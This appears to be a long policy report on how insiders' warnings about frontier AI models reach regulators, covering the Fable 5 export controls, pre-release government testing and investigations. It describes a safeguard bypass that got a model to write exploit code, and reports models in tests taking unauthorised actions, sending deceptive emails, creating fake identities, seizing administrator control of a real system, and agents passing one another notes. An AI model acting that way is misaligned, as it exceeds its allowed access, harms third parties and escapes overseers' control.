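Jassy's biggest advantage was that he could speak to the Treasury Secretary within hours. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, supplied it with computing power and advised governments on security. An ordinary employee would more likely fill in a form and wait in the SEC's queue of tips. The employee might also choose the wrong agency. Neither the SEC nor the FTC can issue an export-control letter, so someone there would have to recognise the danger and pass the warning to the Commerce Department.

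The calls from other companies gave officials several sources within a day. Colleagues at a developer can also report together, as the thirteen signatories of the 2024 open letter did, but recruiting each additional person takes time and increases the risk that the company will learn of the plan.

Amazon could give the government a report written by its own researchers without taking anything from Anthropic's files. An employee's internal test report may be more detailed than Amazon's, but it belongs to the employer and is risky to copy. Writing a summary from memory avoids some of that risk but gives officials less to check.

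The result was also easy to reproduce because Fable 5 was on sale. Government testers could try the method on the same product Amazon had used, without asking Anthropic for access. With an unreleased model, they would need the developer to provide it or would have to rely on the employee's documents. But Amazon reported the flaw two days after launch, so even an instant response could only have led to a withdrawal.

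Officials also had a legal power suited to the danger, because they could describe a hacking tool available to foreigners as an export problem. They could probably do the same with a model that helped people make biological weapons. Such a letter would be a poor response to a warning that a chatbot encouraged teenagers to harm themselves, because keeping foreigners away from the model would not protect American users. An employee with that evidence would have to use consumer law, even if the harm were more certain.

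Finally, Trump approved the order soon after officials decided to restrict access, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*. His approval removed the usual delay while agencies argue over who should act. An employee cannot arrange presidential approval, and it may depend on how the administration feels about the company. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, after a dispute over military uses of its models. Sacks denied that the dispute influenced the order, but officials who already distrusted Anthropic were probably more willing to believe the worst about its safeguards. A similar warning about a company they trusted might have led to longer discussion.

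An employee could get some of these advantages by persuading an outside evaluator, or a company with early access, to repeat the test and call officials. But an employee who told a business partner instead of the right authority might have no legal protection, and the partner might not want to accuse a company it works with.

### Whether the warning was accurate

Both sides accepted that Amazon's researchers had got around one of Fable 5's safeguards. They disagreed about how much danger this revealed.

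Anthropic argued that the method was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit code. Anthropic also said nobody had found a universal method, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities at once.

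Outside security experts largely agreed. Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with the findings. She argued that defenders need models to do the same kind of work the researchers had gotten them to do. Kahn (2026) reported that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to withdraw the controls. They wrote that Mythos-class models were good, but not uniquely good, at finding and exploiting flaws, and that other models could already do similar reviews.

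Officials told Politico that Amazon's findings gave them "proof" of a national security problem, and Sacks described the bypass as making a cyber weapon operable. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because they had not reached Mythos's level. Mythos may well be far more dangerous than those models overall, but that does not show that Amazon's method unlocked the abilities behind that danger.

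Officials also blamed Anthropic's attitude. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that officials would not have issued the order if Anthropic had fixed the flaw or paused access instead of dismissing the finding. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a senior official making the same complaint. This may explain the order better than the technical evidence does, because officials have less reason to trust a company with a large flaw if it seems not to care about a small one.

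The public evidence favours Anthropic on how serious the flaw was. Anthropic named the models it had tested, so others with Amazon's report could check the comparison, while the government does not appear to have published any tests. However, Anthropic had an interest in the result and had chosen Moussouris to review the report. The officials have a stronger case that Anthropic could have done more. Within three weeks, the company trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests) that stopped the reported method more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often, which may be why Anthropic had not wanted to add one for a flaw it thought minor.

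The views of the government's own testers are less clear. Kessler told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, as the source of its assessments. Yet Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI may have thought the safeguards were strong overall but this gap still needed fixing. If so, its view was closer to Anthropic's than the order suggests.

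A warning can thus be correct about a flaw and still overstate the danger. In an ordinary investigation, officials have months to check for this before they act, but in June they had less than a day. Hundreds of millions of people lost access to a product while experts argued about whether the flaw mattered.

### Nineteen days offline

Officials did most of the checking after the shutdown. Anthropic's senior technical staff had arrived in Washington by Sunday, June 14, but two days later the talks reached an impasse. CAISI and the NSA judged the company's first changes inadequate and asked for more.

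On June 26, Lutnick waived the licence requirement for an approved list of organisations using Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the waiver covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access. The government still restricted Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, because it was meant for the general public. The next day, Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) reported that the Pentagon and the NSA had yet to approve its return. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was also on hold at the time.

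The government lifted the controls on June 30, 18 days after it imposed them, and Anthropic restored service on July 1. Press accounts of the dispute's length range from two weeks to 20 days, partly because they count from different events. Fable 5 was offline for 19 days from shutdown to return, about a quarter of Anthropic's median interval between flagship releases. In 2023, ChatGPT took 29 days to return in Italy. In both cases, the developer added safeguards before the regulator let it resume service.

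Amazon's warning arrived in time by this report's standard, because it led to a withdrawal and a new safeguard. But it did not protect anyone during the three days Fable 5 was publicly available.

### Anthropic's call for a process set by law

Anthropic complied with the order but objected to how the government made it. On the night of the shutdown, the company wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set by law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It argued that applying the June 12 standard to every developer would essentially halt new frontier releases, since no company can make a model whose safeguards can never be bypassed.

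Amodei had called for such a law in an essay published on June 10, two days before the letter arrived. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, he proposed mandatory testing by qualified outsiders for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. He wanted the government to be able to block a model if those tests showed unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism.

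When the models returned, Anthropic proposed a common scale for rating how severe a bypass is. It would measure how much the bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's method would score low on at least the first measure. Such a scale could also help an employee who raises a warning, because officials could quickly compare the warning with earlier ones. But Anthropic was drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, so the companies that might be the subject of a warning would help decide what counted as serious.

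Some members of Congress from both parties also wanted clearer rules, and on June 18 they sent Lutnick twelve questions (Members of Congress, 2026). They asked what evidence the department had, whether it had skipped a required public notice, whether it had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem, and what the company had to do to get the controls lifted. They requested answers by June 26, four days before the government lifted the controls.

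A law that required notice and a hearing before every order would make a one-day response impossible unless it included an exception for emergencies. But the law could also save time by requiring outside testers to examine each model before launch, so that they already had access when an insider's warning arrived. With an agreed standard for which flaws were serious enough to act on, officials wouldn't have to argue about it, and employees would know which office to contact.

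The administration has so far avoided committing to one approach. In July, Kessler told the House committee that he expected more rules on frontier releases but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". He pointed to the voluntary arrangement in the June 2 executive order and said companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they chose not to take part.

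## Government review before a model is released

The US government now tests some frontier models before their developers release them. In the summer of 2026, officials asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6, and general release came 13 days later. Reviewers who already have a model could check an insider's warning far faster than an agency that has to open an investigation. But they cannot order a developer to delay a launch, and the government does not appear to have published a way for insiders to contact them.

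### What early access changes

Officials who test a model before its public launch have the most important evidence before anyone complains. They also have professional model testers on staff. If an insider described a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, a reviewer could try it the same afternoon. In June, the NSA confirmed Amazon's finding about Fable 5 within 19 hours, but the model had already been on sale for two days.

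Reviewers may also get access that customers don't. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, says in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that developers often give government testers versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testers can then measure what the underlying model can do and, separately, how well the safeguards contain it.

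Access to the model helps reviewers less when a warning is about people's conduct. If an employee reports that a manager hid a bad test result, reviewers could rerun the test, and that might be enough to show the danger, but they would need documents or witnesses to establish what the manager did.

### CAISI's agreements with five developers

CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements. Its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from August 2024, and it has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft, and xAI joined on May 5, 2026.

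By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month since the first agreements, including some of unreleased advanced models. The agreements also cover testing after release, so the total does not show how many models CAISI examined before launch. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and CAISI can run tests on classified systems.

CAISI reports its findings to developers, which decide how to respond. NIST describes the aim as "voluntary product improvements". The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reports that officials are not blocking releases under the agreements, though the reviews could influence how and when models are released.

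Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the administration carried out a new executive order. Without these reports, it is harder for insiders to judge whether to speak up about a problem, because they can't check whether CAISI's testers have already found it.

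### The executive order of June 2

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on June 2, 2026, a week before Anthropic released Fable 5. The order gave agencies 60 days to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities and to design a voluntary framework for early access. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days.

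Earlier drafts set the period at 90 days. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a client briefing from a Washington lobbying firm, calls the cut to 30 days a "minor win" for the technology industry. A 90-day review would have been longer than the median interval between flagship releases at OpenAI or Anthropic. Thirty days is a little over half of OpenAI's interval and about two-fifths of Anthropic's.

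Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to other "trusted partners", which are selected organisations that get it early. If a limited preview follows the 30 days, officials have some extra time before general release. Press accounts, such as *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026), often describe the period as coming before public release instead.

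The designation depends only on a model's hacking ability. The framework might therefore not cover an employee's concern that a model helped people make biological weapons, although CAISI could test for that danger under its own agreements. A warning that a chatbot harmed vulnerable users would not fit either arrangement well.

Reviewers could also have a heavy workload. At their median release intervals, OpenAI and Anthropic together release eleven or twelve flagship models a year. A full 30-day review of each would add up to about 350 days of reviewing a year for these two companies alone.

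### What is known about the framework

The administration finished the framework by its August 1 deadline but did not publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials presented the final version to companies on August 4 but did not let anyone scan or photograph it. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that some of the companies were working from memory a month later. The text was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

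People briefed on the August meetings described parts of the framework to Axios. *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. It excludes models whose weights the developer publishes. Officials from several agencies share the review, with no single office in charge. During the review, the submitted model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it.

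Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for launch. Reviewers then test roughly what customers will get, but they start late in development. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI's researchers traced the Hugging Face breach to early May, when agents working on tests of an unreleased model began leaving one another notes in an internal software repository. A review of a launch-ready model might never have detected this. An employee who noticed the notes in May could have reported them to officials if there had been an office to receive such reports.

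Axios' sources also said that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If she is right, the rule would reduce the danger from internal deployment, which other arrangements mostly do not address. It would also leave fewer people able to notice something wrong during those 30 days.

### What reviewers can order

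The order gives reviewers no power to compel developers. The relevant section does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials can test a model, designate it as covered, tell the developer what they found and ask for changes. The developer can refuse to make the changes, or decline to submit the model at all. The European Commission, by contrast, can compel access to a model and order its withdrawal.

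But the order leaves other legal powers in place, including the export controls that took Fable 5 offline ten days after Trump signed it. A reviewer who found a serious flaw could report it to the Commerce Department, which could require a licence before launch. Developers therefore have good reason to treat a request as more than a suggestion.

### The GPT-5.6 delay

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a review of this kind before the framework existed. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company had been showing the model to the government for about a month before its preview. The White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy then asked OpenAI to limit the launch to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*,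 this was the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before launch. A source said officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | OpenAI starts previewing GPT-5.6 to the government |
| June 24 | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tells staff about the limited release and discusses the model with Commerce Secretary Lutnick |
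| June 26 | Preview opens to about 20 companies |
| July 7 | OpenAI announces general release, after further CAISI testing |
| July 9 | General release |

In a memo on June 25, Altman wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to The Information. OpenAI had expected it might have to stagger the release, but not that officials would approve each customer. Its executives could not give details of how officials chose which customers to approve, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*.

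During the preview, CAISI kept testing while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). Altman later said that the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, and called the government's technical capabilities "impressive" (Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026)). If some of those changes were new safeguards, the review achieved what an insider would hope to achieve by raising a warning.

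The request probably delayed general release by no more than the 13 days that followed the preview, because OpenAI had already planned two more weeks of testing by people before the full launch and might have chosen a staged release anyway. Thirteen days is 17% of the 77 days between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and 23% of the 56 days between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. The delay does not seem to have held up Astra, since 56 days is exactly OpenAI's median interval between releases.

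The government's involvement lasted much longer than the delay. Officials had about six weeks between the first previews and general release, about as long as the 42 days Anthropic's staff had with Mythos Preview before its release. Anyone at OpenAI who spotted a problem in early June could have reached officials who were already looking at the model, if they knew who those officials were.

### Releases since July

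The government does not appear to have publicly asked for another limited release since GPT-5.6, but developers have still shared models with officials. Google said on July 21 that it gave officials its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before releasing it (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the White House's framework would probably mirror the evaluations already under way, so CAISI's testing may not have changed much.

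OpenAI itself decided to delay GPT-6 Astra. A White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed the administration" of the plan, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The government also does not appear to have asked OpenAI to halt GPT-6.1 Astra in September. OpenAI's system card for Astra lists alignment tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and the evaluation group Apollo Research.

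Developers may have used the framework for Astra, Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6.2 Astra or Fable 5.2, but neither they nor the government seem to have said how many days officials had with any of these models. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the 30-day period is typical or a maximum that developers rarely offer.

Government testing before launch also does not catch everything. In July, the UK institute saw Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol take 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during hacking tests, 17 of them by Mythos 5, Nolan reports. The actions included creating fake identities on the software site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately switched off some safeguards and given the models internet access, so customers might not have seen the same behaviour. But US officials had spent weeks on both models by then, and an insider who had seen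 something similar could have told them what to look for.

### How an insider could reach the reviewers

No public document describes a route for insiders. The "insider-risk" requirements in the executive order concern protecting a submitted model from theft or leaks by people with access to it. CAISI is the official point of contact for the industry, which in practice means the companies. In September, people involved in the process told Axios it was still unclear how even developers should engage with the government or who would review their models.

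An employee could still write to CAISI. But unlike the European Commission's AI Office, CAISI does not appear to offer a confidential form or a deadline for replying, and the employee might not qualify for legal protection. The message could also go unread because several agencies share the review.

Some employees already talk to reviewers as part of their work. OpenAI's experts in Washington could have raised a concern about GPT-5.6 in a single conversation. But they were there to represent the company, and their managers could easily have worked out who had spoken. One of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn had been a contact for an outside evaluator, which is likely to discourage others in that position.

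Reviewers could protect a source better than most investigators can. An FTC lawyer has to ask the company for a particular test report, and the request may point to whoever leaked it. A reviewer with the model on a government system could try the source's prompt without telling the developer.

### A warning on day 5 or day 25

Suppose a developer submits a model for 30 days of government review and plans to give it to trusted partners on day 30. An employee knows a way around the model's hacking safeguards and decides to report it. The warning takes two days to reach the right reviewer, though this figure is a guess and may be optimistic. Confirming the flaw takes one day, about as long as the NSA needed in June. The developer then needs 18 days to fix it, the time from the Fable 5 order to the end of the controls.

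| Step | Warning on day 5 | Warning on day 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer receives it | Day 7 | Day 27 |
| Reviewer confirms the flaw | Day 8 | Day 28 |
| Developer finishes the fix | Day 26 | Day 46 |
| Compared with the planned release | 4 days early | 16 days late |

On these assumptions, the employee must report by day 9 for the fix to be ready on time. A slower check would quickly use up the margin. If reviewers needed a week to confirm the flaw, the fix for the day-5 warning would arrive on day 32.

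A warning on day 25 could still change the release, but only if the developer agreed to wait or to launch with fewer features. Reviewers would have two days to persuade it. They could suggest a limited preview like the one for GPT-5.6, which would move general release to day 43, three days before the fix was ready. If the developer refused, the Commerce Department could send an export-control letter. It did so in about a day in June, though in unusually favourable circumstances.

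Late warnings may well be more common than early ones. Developers finish their safeguards near the end, as OpenAI did with Astra, and an employee cannot object on day 5 to a judgement made later.

A prompt that defeats a safeguard is also about the easiest kind of warning to check. If an employee reported that a model behaved well in tests but badly during long tasks on a company network, reviewers would have to recreate those conditions. Judging by METR's 78 days at Anthropic, a 30-day review might not leave enough time for that, even if the warning came on the first day.

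### Objections to the current system

Critics disagree about whether the arrangement is too weak or too strong. Participation is voluntary, so a company with something to hide can decline review or submit a version that differs from the one it later sells. The framework also excludes open models, which nobody can withdraw after release. In the system's defence, five large developers have agreed to testing, and the companies at the August meeting accepted the framework, according to Nolan. A mandatory scheme would need a law that Congress has not passed. Still, review does not help an insider at a company that avoids it, where a warning would probably matter most.

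People with otherwise very different views have criticized the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Forlini, said that the country "can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) objected to a "black-boxed evaluation framework" whose criteria would not be public. Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency to conduct the reviews publicly and has co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act to bring this about.

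A White House official answered that officials need not "broadcast" a document just because it is unclassified. The argument for keeping the hacking tests secret is stronger, since a developer could train a model to pass them and an enemy could learn what American agencies worry about. But this does not explain why the procedure is secret, because the administration could publish an address for warnings and a promise of confidentiality without revealing any of the tests.

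Several critics think the government has created a licensing system without admitting it. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, calls it an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules, and the Wharton researcher Jonathan Iwry calls it a "backdoor" one, according to Roytburg and Nolan. The White House denies this. When Axios reported that OpenAI had received permission to release GPT-5.6, an official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release.

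That describes the order correctly, but it is hard to reconcile with what happened in June. Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had "tested and approved" the model, according to Axios' source. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* cites a source who said Washington had warned OpenAI not to release the model without approval. OpenAI agreed to the limits less than two weeks after the government had forced its main rival's best models offline. Informal pressure like this can work quickly, which might help an insider, but it also depends on officials' goodwill towards the company, and an insider cannot predict that.

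OpenAI objected to the government choosing its customers, and wrote that the process kept the best tools from "users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders, and global partners". Officials could favour some companies over others, and a company they left out had no published criteria to cite and no way to appeal. But a short preview gives defenders time to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get the same model. Anthropic had voluntarily limited Mythos Preview to selected partners in April, and OpenAI accepted the arrangement as the quickest way to a broad release.

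The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that NIST write public criteria for trusted partners, with advice from the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency. The federation also objects that the NSA both sets the threshold for covered models and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. It recommends that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models, while government agencies keep the final decision. The federation accepts that another assessor would take more time, a serious drawback in a review of only 30 days. But it would give insiders a second group of qualified people to approach who do not depend on developers for money.

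## What companies change while an investigation is still open

A company can change its behaviour long before an investigation ends, so comparing investigation times with release cycles may understate the effect an insider's warning can have. xAI restricted its Grok image tool within hours of California announcing an investigation, and OpenAI accepted safety conditions so that two attorneys general would not oppose its restructuring. But these changes affected a product feature and company rules, and no developer appears to have delayed or cancelled a more capable model because of an open investigation.

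### How an open investigation puts pressure on a company

Once a company receives a subpoena or a civil investigative demand, its lawyers have to assume that officials will read what employees write about the next launch. A manager who overrules a tester's warning creates a record that the company knew of the danger. This gives managers a reason to listen to testers, but also a reason to discuss their warnings in person without taking notes.

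The company also has to keep its existing records. In the Grok case, the European Commission ordered X to preserve data about the chatbot through 2026, according to Particle News. An order like this has no direct effect on a launch, but it makes deleting a bad test result riskier, which helps an insider whose story officials check months later.

Publicity can push a company to change before officials act, because users, advertisers and politicians react to the same reports. Business customers may also hesitate to build on a model that the government could restrict. In June 2026, the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models (Fortune, 2026). This is weak evidence about ordinary customers, because the Pentagon had its own dispute with Anthropic.

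A publicly traded company must disclose serious legal risks, and investors may respond by paying less for its shares or asking awkward questions. A company can also offer commitments to close a case. The company gets certainty, and officials get changes within weeks or months that a court might take years to order. TikTok did this in 2024 when it gave up the rewards programme in TikTok Lite.

Except for publicity, these pressures start only when the company learns of the investigation, which may be months after it opens. A tip still waiting for agency review doesn't create them.

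### Cannon's "regulation by delay" argument

Charles Cannon, a defence lawyer who used to work in the SEC's enforcement division, argues that the agency can change companies' conduct just by leaving cases open (*Regulation by Delay and the SEC's Unfinished Wells Reform*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, June 2026). An investigation makes it harder to raise money, keep a bank and buy insurance for directors, and key staff and business partners leave. Companies respond by dropping products, leaving markets or avoiding lawful activity, because they cannot predict whether the agency will charge them.

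Cannon objects that nobody has to justify these effects, because there is no charge to contest, no vote by the commissioners and no judge. He thinks staff let cases stay open without acting in bad faith. If they close a case, they give up the chance to bring it later and may look foolish if new evidence appears, whereas leaving it open has little downside for them.

His remedy applies after a Wells notice, the SEC's warning that staff plan to recommend charges. Within about 180 days of the company's written response or meeting, staff would have to recommend a case, close the investigation or get a senior official's permission to continue. Supervisors would regularly review cases that stayed open, and the company would receive updates. According to *The Endless Wells Notice Limbo* (Morgan and Zaccaro, 2026), companies cannot enforce the similar limit in the Dodd-Frank Act because courts have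 treated it as an internal instruction to the agency.

If Cannon is right, the effect he objects to could help an insider who wants a company to be more careful, because a warning could change the company's plans without the SEC proving anything. But his evidence is one unresolved investigation into sales of precious metals for retirement accounts, and he does not estimate how often companies drop products under investigation. A mistaken warning would also create just as much pressure as a correct one.

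His argument only partly applies to frontier developers. A small firm may not survive losing its bank, but Anthropic has raised $141 billion and has $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of its stock-market filing. Cannon's firms also stop selling a product because it may be illegal to sell, whereas a developer worried about a misleading statement can correct it and launch anyway. The delay he describes comes late, after staff have gathered most of their evidence. At its median pace, OpenAI would release three flagship models during the 180 days alone.

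The argument is stronger when an investigation could spoil something a developer needs, such as a public share sale. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing for one in 2026.

### What the stock-market filings disclose

OpenAI filed confidentially for its IPO in June, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, so outsiders cannot read what it told the SEC about investigations. The 42-state subpoena arrived a few days later. Condon reported that OpenAI replied by listing existing protections for young users, including age prediction, parental tools and a ban on advertising aimed at children.

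The share sale has since moved twice. In September, OpenAI ruled out an offering in 2026 as its chief executive, Sam Altman, raised concerns about AI safety (The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026)). By December 1 it was aiming for the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). It had also cut its target valuation in a separate private fundraising from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion because investors were less interested than it had hoped. Neither report cites an investigation as a cause. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra between the two announcements, so whatever delayed the share sale did not prevent the company from releasing a new model.

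Anthropic's public IPO filing discloses the FTC's October demand (Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*). Its risk section runs to about 94 pages, longer than in a confidential draft that Reuters had seen. Curi reported that Anthropic told investors the FTC investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design. Anthropic also warned of "disproportionate regulatory action" over its views on safety (Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*).

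Companies include these warnings about what might happen partly to protect themselves from lawsuits if the share price falls, so the warnings are poor evidence that Anthropic had changed anything. Fable 5.2 came out two weeks after the filing.

The filing does describe one delay to a more capable model. Anthropic put off pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) for its next frontier base model by more than a month. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), it did so to strengthen protection against theft of the model's weights. The delay was more than two-fifths of Anthropic's median interval between flagship releases, although a late start to training does not necessarily delay a launch by the same amount. Anthropic did not attribute the delay to an investigation.

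Almazora also describes testing failures that Anthropic had not disclosed before. An outside partner's test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet, and four models reached real computer systems in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. One used a stored password to take administrator control of another organisation's system. Anthropic suspended some pre-release cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training environments. These changes make another escape less likely, but they could leave the company with less evidence about what its next model can do.

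Anthropic wrote in the disclosure that it had found no evidence of the models trying to evade human oversight. An employee with logs showing otherwise could take them to the SEC as evidence of a false statement to investors.

Investors can also push a developer to go faster. Anthropic warned investors in a filing that more pauses like the one in training could delay revenue and let competitors pull ahead. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will not slow frontier development unless the rest of the industry does too. A shareholder who believes this has a reason to dislike any delay, including one caused by an insider's warning.

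### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

State officials have obtained their most detailed safety commitments from a frontier developer through a review of its corporate structure. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2024 it planned to become a for-profit company that the nonprofit would no longer oversee. Attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI wanted assurance that the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, would not oppose the plan.

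OpenAI changed its plan well before Delaware or California finished reviewing it. After the two states' attorneys general pressed the company, it announced in 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review on October 9, 2024, and announced 384 days later, on October 28, 2025, that she had no objection. California's Rob Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office had investigated for a year and a half.

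The final conditions appear in Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and in California's signed agreement, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025):

- On safety and security questions, directors of the for-profit company may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.
- A Safety and Security Committee stays within the nonprofit. It can require safeguards and even halt a release, including when the model falls within OpenAI's own risk limits.
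- The committee's chair may not sit on the for-profit company's board, but can attend its meetings and receives its safety information.
- Senior company officials must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, and more often if needed.
- OpenAI must continue to reduce risks to teenagers.

The attorneys general preserved the committee's power to halt a release. By California's account, the committee already had this power, and its general authority came from a board decision of September 15, 2024, which was 24 days before Delaware opened its review. The conditions make it harder for OpenAI to weaken the committee quietly, since the company must warn both offices of important changes.

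The attorneys general did not get the power to stop a release themselves. OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before certain corporate changes, such as a change of control, but does not have to notify the state of a new model. At OpenAI's median pace, a flagship release cycle fits between two quarterly meetings. The committee could act on a warning without a subpoena or a judge, but neither document describes a way for employees to contact it.

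In October 2025, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control of OpenAI "illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). OpenAI has since delayed GPT-6 Astra and halted GPT-6.1 Astra over safety, which makes the company look more cautious than he implied. It is unclear whether the committee had any part in either decision.

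The open reviews did not delay model releases. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ten months into Delaware's review. The offices had leverage over the restructuring because OpenAI could not safely complete it without their assurance, which it did not need to launch a model.

California agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI had given it accurate information and left out nothing important. An employee who could show that OpenAI had misdescribed the committee's powers would therefore give Bonta's office a reason to reopen the deal. Any dispute would go to a court in San Francisco, so it would probably take much longer than a release cycle.

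### Grok in January 2026

xAI updated Grok in December 2025 to let users edit images, The Markup (2026) reported. Within weeks, people were using it to make sexualised images of real women and children. California's attorney general said on January 14 that this had been going on for two weeks, which puts the start at about New Year.

| Date | Event | Days since previous |
|---|---|---|
| About Dec 31, 2025 | Sexualised images made with Grok start spreading widely on X | – |
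| Jan 9, 2026 | xAI limits image generation to paying subscribers | About 9 |
| Jan 14 | California announces an investigation | 5 |
| Jan 14, late | xAI blocks all users from editing images of real people into revealing clothing | Less than 1 |
| Jan 16 | California sends a cease-and-desist letter | 2 |
| Jan 26 | The European Commission opens a formal investigation | 10 |

Nolan (2026) gives the date of the subscriber limit, and Pakistan Today's *xAI puts limits on Grok image editing after concerns from California, Europe* (2026) gives the date of the editing block. Bloomberg had reported California's announcement by 12:50 p.m. Eastern Time (Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026)), so the announcement and the block were hours apart. The same day, xAI's owner, Elon Musk, was still arguing that Grok only makes what users ask for, according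 to Insurance Journal's *Musk's xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026).

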